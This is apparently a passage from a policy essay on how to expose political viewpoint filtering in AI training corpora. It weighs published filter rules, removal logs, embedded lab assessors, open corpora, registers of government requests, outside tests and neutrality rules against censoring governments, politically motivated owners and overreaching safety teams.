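To expose a viewpoint filter, a developer would have to disclose each filter's rule and purpose, how much text it removed from each subject and language, and who asked for it.

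Whether a safeguard would prevent misuse depends on who is responsible for the filtering. A government might order developers to remove criticism of it, and also control the regulator and the courts. An owner might tell staff to remove opinions the owner considers false. A safety team with no political aim might remove extremist propaganda with a classifier that also discards news reports and histories of extremism. The table gives a judgment of how well each safeguard would work in each case.

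| Safeguard | Government that writes the rules | Owner with a political aim | Safety team that overreaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of sources, as now | no | no | no |
| Published filter rules | no, since it can order secrecy | only if someone can check them | yes |
| Record of removals, open to auditors | no, and it could endanger critics | yes, if complete | yes |
| Assessors inside the company | no | yes, while the owner lets them stay | yes, if they don't share its assumptions |
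| Fully open corpus and code | only as a comparison | only as a comparison | yes |
| Record of government requests | only for requests made abroad | no | rarely |
| Outside tests and competing models | partly | partly | partly |

### Published rules and a record of removals

Publishing the rules should work best against honest mistakes. The safety team has no wish to hide its filter, and a historian who read the labelling examples might notice that they treated every mention of an extremist group as support for it. Because C4's blocklist was public, Dodge and colleagues could rebuild the dataset without it and see what the list had removed.

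If a developer published its full filter, spammers and propagandists could rewrite their pages to pass it, and a detailed list of weapons terms could help someone looking for dangerous research. The developer could reduce both risks by publishing the definition of each category and the measured error rates while showing the exact terms only to auditors.

An owner with a political aim could publish a harmless rule and secretly apply another. To catch this, an auditor needs a record of every removal to compare with the published rules. For text from Common Crawl, the record would need fairly little storage, since the archive already holds a copy of each page. The Olmo 3 team discarded about 243 billion documents in its first cleaning steps and its removal of duplicates. A record of 100 bytes per document would have room for its location in the archive, a digital fingerprint and a code for the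 filter that removed it. The whole log would then take up about 24 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. But the developer would have to store copies of any licensed or private text that it removed.

Publishing everything in the discard pile would be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues consider obtaining the relevant text the main obstacle to restoring a filtered model's knowledge of biological weapons, and a public pile already sorted by a weapons classifier would supply that text. The pile may also contain personal data, or images of child abuse that are illegal to possess.

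A developer should therefore let only a few approved inspectors read the removed weapons text, but a dishonest owner could then hide removed political writing in the same restricted pile. The inspectors could check for this by reading a random sample. If 5% of the restricted documents were ordinary political writing, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of them more than 99% of the time.

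The record could do real harm under a repressive government, because a log of discarded criticism shows where the criticism is and often who wrote it. A government that could compel the developer to hand over the log could use it to find both. The Qing court similarly used its lists of banned titles to search for more copies. Storing only digital fingerprints would not protect the writers, because anyone with the Common Crawl archive could calculate the same fingerprints and match them. China's data standard already requires developers to keep filtering records for assessors, and in a country like that, a log would probably help censors more than the public.

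### Assessors inside the laboratories

Restricted records are only useful if someone outside the company's control can read them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

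It is unclear whether either arrangement lets assessors examine pretraining filters. The reports METR published that autumn covered other subjects, such as how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and how well OpenAI monitored its AI agents. Adding training data to the scope would be inexpensive, since assessors with the raw text and logs could trace a thousand political documents through the filters with little computing power.

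Redaction might be a bigger obstacle. Anthropic redacted the published report on research speed, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it might help other developers move faster. Companies have the same commercial reason to hide their filtering rules, so an assessor might be able to publish a conclusion about political filtering but not the evidence for it.

Assessors can also lose their independence. They work inside the company with its permission, so they may soften a report to avoid losing access. People who assess AI safety will also often share the safety team's outlook, and they may be much better at noticing dangerous text that a filter missed than memoirs and news reports that it wrongly removed. Including a historian or a journalist among the assessors would help, as would letting the writers most affected by a filter choose some of the documents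 to trace.

Assessors would be useful against an owner with a political aim mainly because the owner could not be sure what they would find. But the owner could end the assessments unless a law required them. Such a law would not help if the government were the censor, because the government could choose the assessors and have them look only for banned text, as Chinese inspectors do.

### Open corpora

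When a developer publishes both its corpus and its filtering code, outsiders can check the filtering without special access. The Olmo 3 team did this, and because most of its text came from Common Crawl, anyone with enough computing power can rerun the filters and read what they remove. An open corpus without the raw text and code is much less useful because it shows only what survived the filter, so a government could censor a corpus before publishing it as "open".

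Most companies won't publish their training data, because they use licensed and private text they have no right to share and they regard their selection of data as a commercial advantage. An owner who wanted to hide a political filter would also have no reason to publish the data.

Open corpora can still help expose filtering by other developers. Researchers can train a model on an open corpus and compare it with a suspect model to get a better idea of what the suspect model should have learned from the public web. Open corpora also preserve text that other developers remove, and anyone repairing a filtered open-weight model would need that text.

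### Records of government requests

A developer may filter training data because an official asked it to, and neither the European form nor California's law requires developers to disclose such requests. In summer 2026, the Oversight Board tried to learn about them by sending freedom-of-information requests to 16 government agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Board member Asare-Kyei describes this effort in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (2026).

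The Board asked whether the agencies had sought users' prompts or models' answers from AI companies, or had asked companies to make models produce or withhold particular information. It also asked whether the agencies had wanted models to promote or avoid particular opinions or factual claims. It requested the legal basis for any such contact, with data and examples.

None of the agencies supplied what the Board asked for. Twelve, including all seven in Brazil and Germany, said they did not have the information or a relevant policy. Britain's technology department said answering would cost too much, and did not reply after the Board narrowed the request. London's Metropolitan Police would not confirm or deny having most of the information, citing national security among other reasons. India's Election Commission cited trade secrets and commercial confidence, and South Africa's communications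 department gave no formal response.

These answers are weak evidence of secret pressure, since an agency that had never contacted an AI company would also say it had no information. The Board also had to choose countries with workable freedom-of-information laws, which left out many of the governments most likely to demand political filtering. Its questions were about prompts and answers, not training data, so an agency that had asked a company to drop a source from its corpus might have thought none of them applied.

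Companies could provide better evidence by publishing their own records of government demands. According to Asare-Kyei, Anthropic and OpenAI report how many government requests for user data they receive and how many they comply with, but give almost no information about what the requests contain. A more useful register would give the date, the agency, the legal basis, the subject, and whether the company changed its training data, post-training or run-time controls. It should also include conditions for public contracts, such as those in the American order on "woke AI", because a company might change a model to win a contract without receiving a demand.

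A government can forbid companies to publish its requests. A company operating in several countries could still disclose requests from the other governments. It could also report that it had filtered a corpus to comply with a particular country's law, even if it could not describe the order. The register would not help with an owner's private instructions.

### Outside tests and competing models

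Ball and Hackemann want companies to release their methods and data at least to independent auditors, and suggest extending the EU's rules for this purpose. They acknowledge that this fails when a developer is beyond the reach of the law or when the state is the censor. For those cases they propose standard tests that outsiders can run without the developer's help. Existing tests mostly cover one country or a few subjects, and many measure only left-right leanings. Ball and Hackemann want tests that cover political contexts worldwide, also measure authoritarian leanings, and are updated as politics changes. They think a company might welcome a certificate showing that its model suppresses little.

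Such tests would make it harder to hide the effects of a filter, even in countries where nobody can inspect the developer. They would not identify what caused those effects, and a company could train its model to do well on any published list of questions. Keeping some questions secret would reduce this problem, but users would then have to trust the people who wrote them.

Fisher and colleagues' second proposal is to keep many models available, which they call "neutrality through diversity". They compare this to a press in which no single newspaper is neutral. Competition has already helped expose censorship, since Pan and Xu could measure the refusals of Chinese models only by comparing them with American ones. But competing models are less independent than competing newspapers if they learn from the same web crawls. Ceron and colleagues found that the political positions in three open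 corpora were almost identical. If a government has kept criticism off the public web, adding another model trained on that web won't restore the missing criticism.

Competition also depends on people using more than one model. Ball and Hackemann therefore recommend teaching the public to look for manipulation, and cite evidence that short lessons can help people recognise misinformation. Omissions are harder to recognise than false claims because readers have no statement to question. The students in Chen and Yang's study began to read uncensored news only after months of encouragement, so a general warning that models may be biased probably won't change many people's habits.

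Ball and Hackemann also ask researchers to discuss misuse honestly in their papers. They cite a review of impact statements from a major AI conference in 2020, which found that most authors focused on the benefits of their work. Another conference still lets authors use a standard sentence when the risks are well known. Ngo and colleagues warned in 2021 that their filter could remove opposition speech, but such warnings don't prevent anyone from using the method. Researchers might do more good by reporting, in every paper on a new filter, how much harmless news and political argument it removes.

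### The risk of a duty to be neutral

A government could go further and forbid developers to favour one side. Such a rule could restrain an owner with a political aim, but someone would have to decide what counts as balance. Suppose a regulator required equal numbers of documents for and against a government, and a corpus contained 20,000 critical documents and 5,000 favourable ones because the government had just killed protesters. The developer could comply by deleting 15,000 critical documents or including each favourable one four times, and the neutrality rule would then have the same effect as a censor's order.

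A vaguer rule would be worse because companies would have to guess what officials wanted. The American order already lists particular ideas about race as contrary to neutrality, and a later government could keep the rule but list different ideas.

A safer rule would require developers to trace matched pairs of documents from opposing sides through their filters, publish the share removed from each side, and explain any large gap. A gap might be justified. For example, if one movement's websites contain far more calls to violence, a fair safety filter will remove more of its pages. The regulator could punish a company for faking the measurement, but not for the balance of its corpus.

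Whoever chose the pairs would still have some influence over the result. Universities, newspapers and groups from opposing political sides could each submit their own pairs, so a company could not satisfy them all by adjusting its filter to suit one group.
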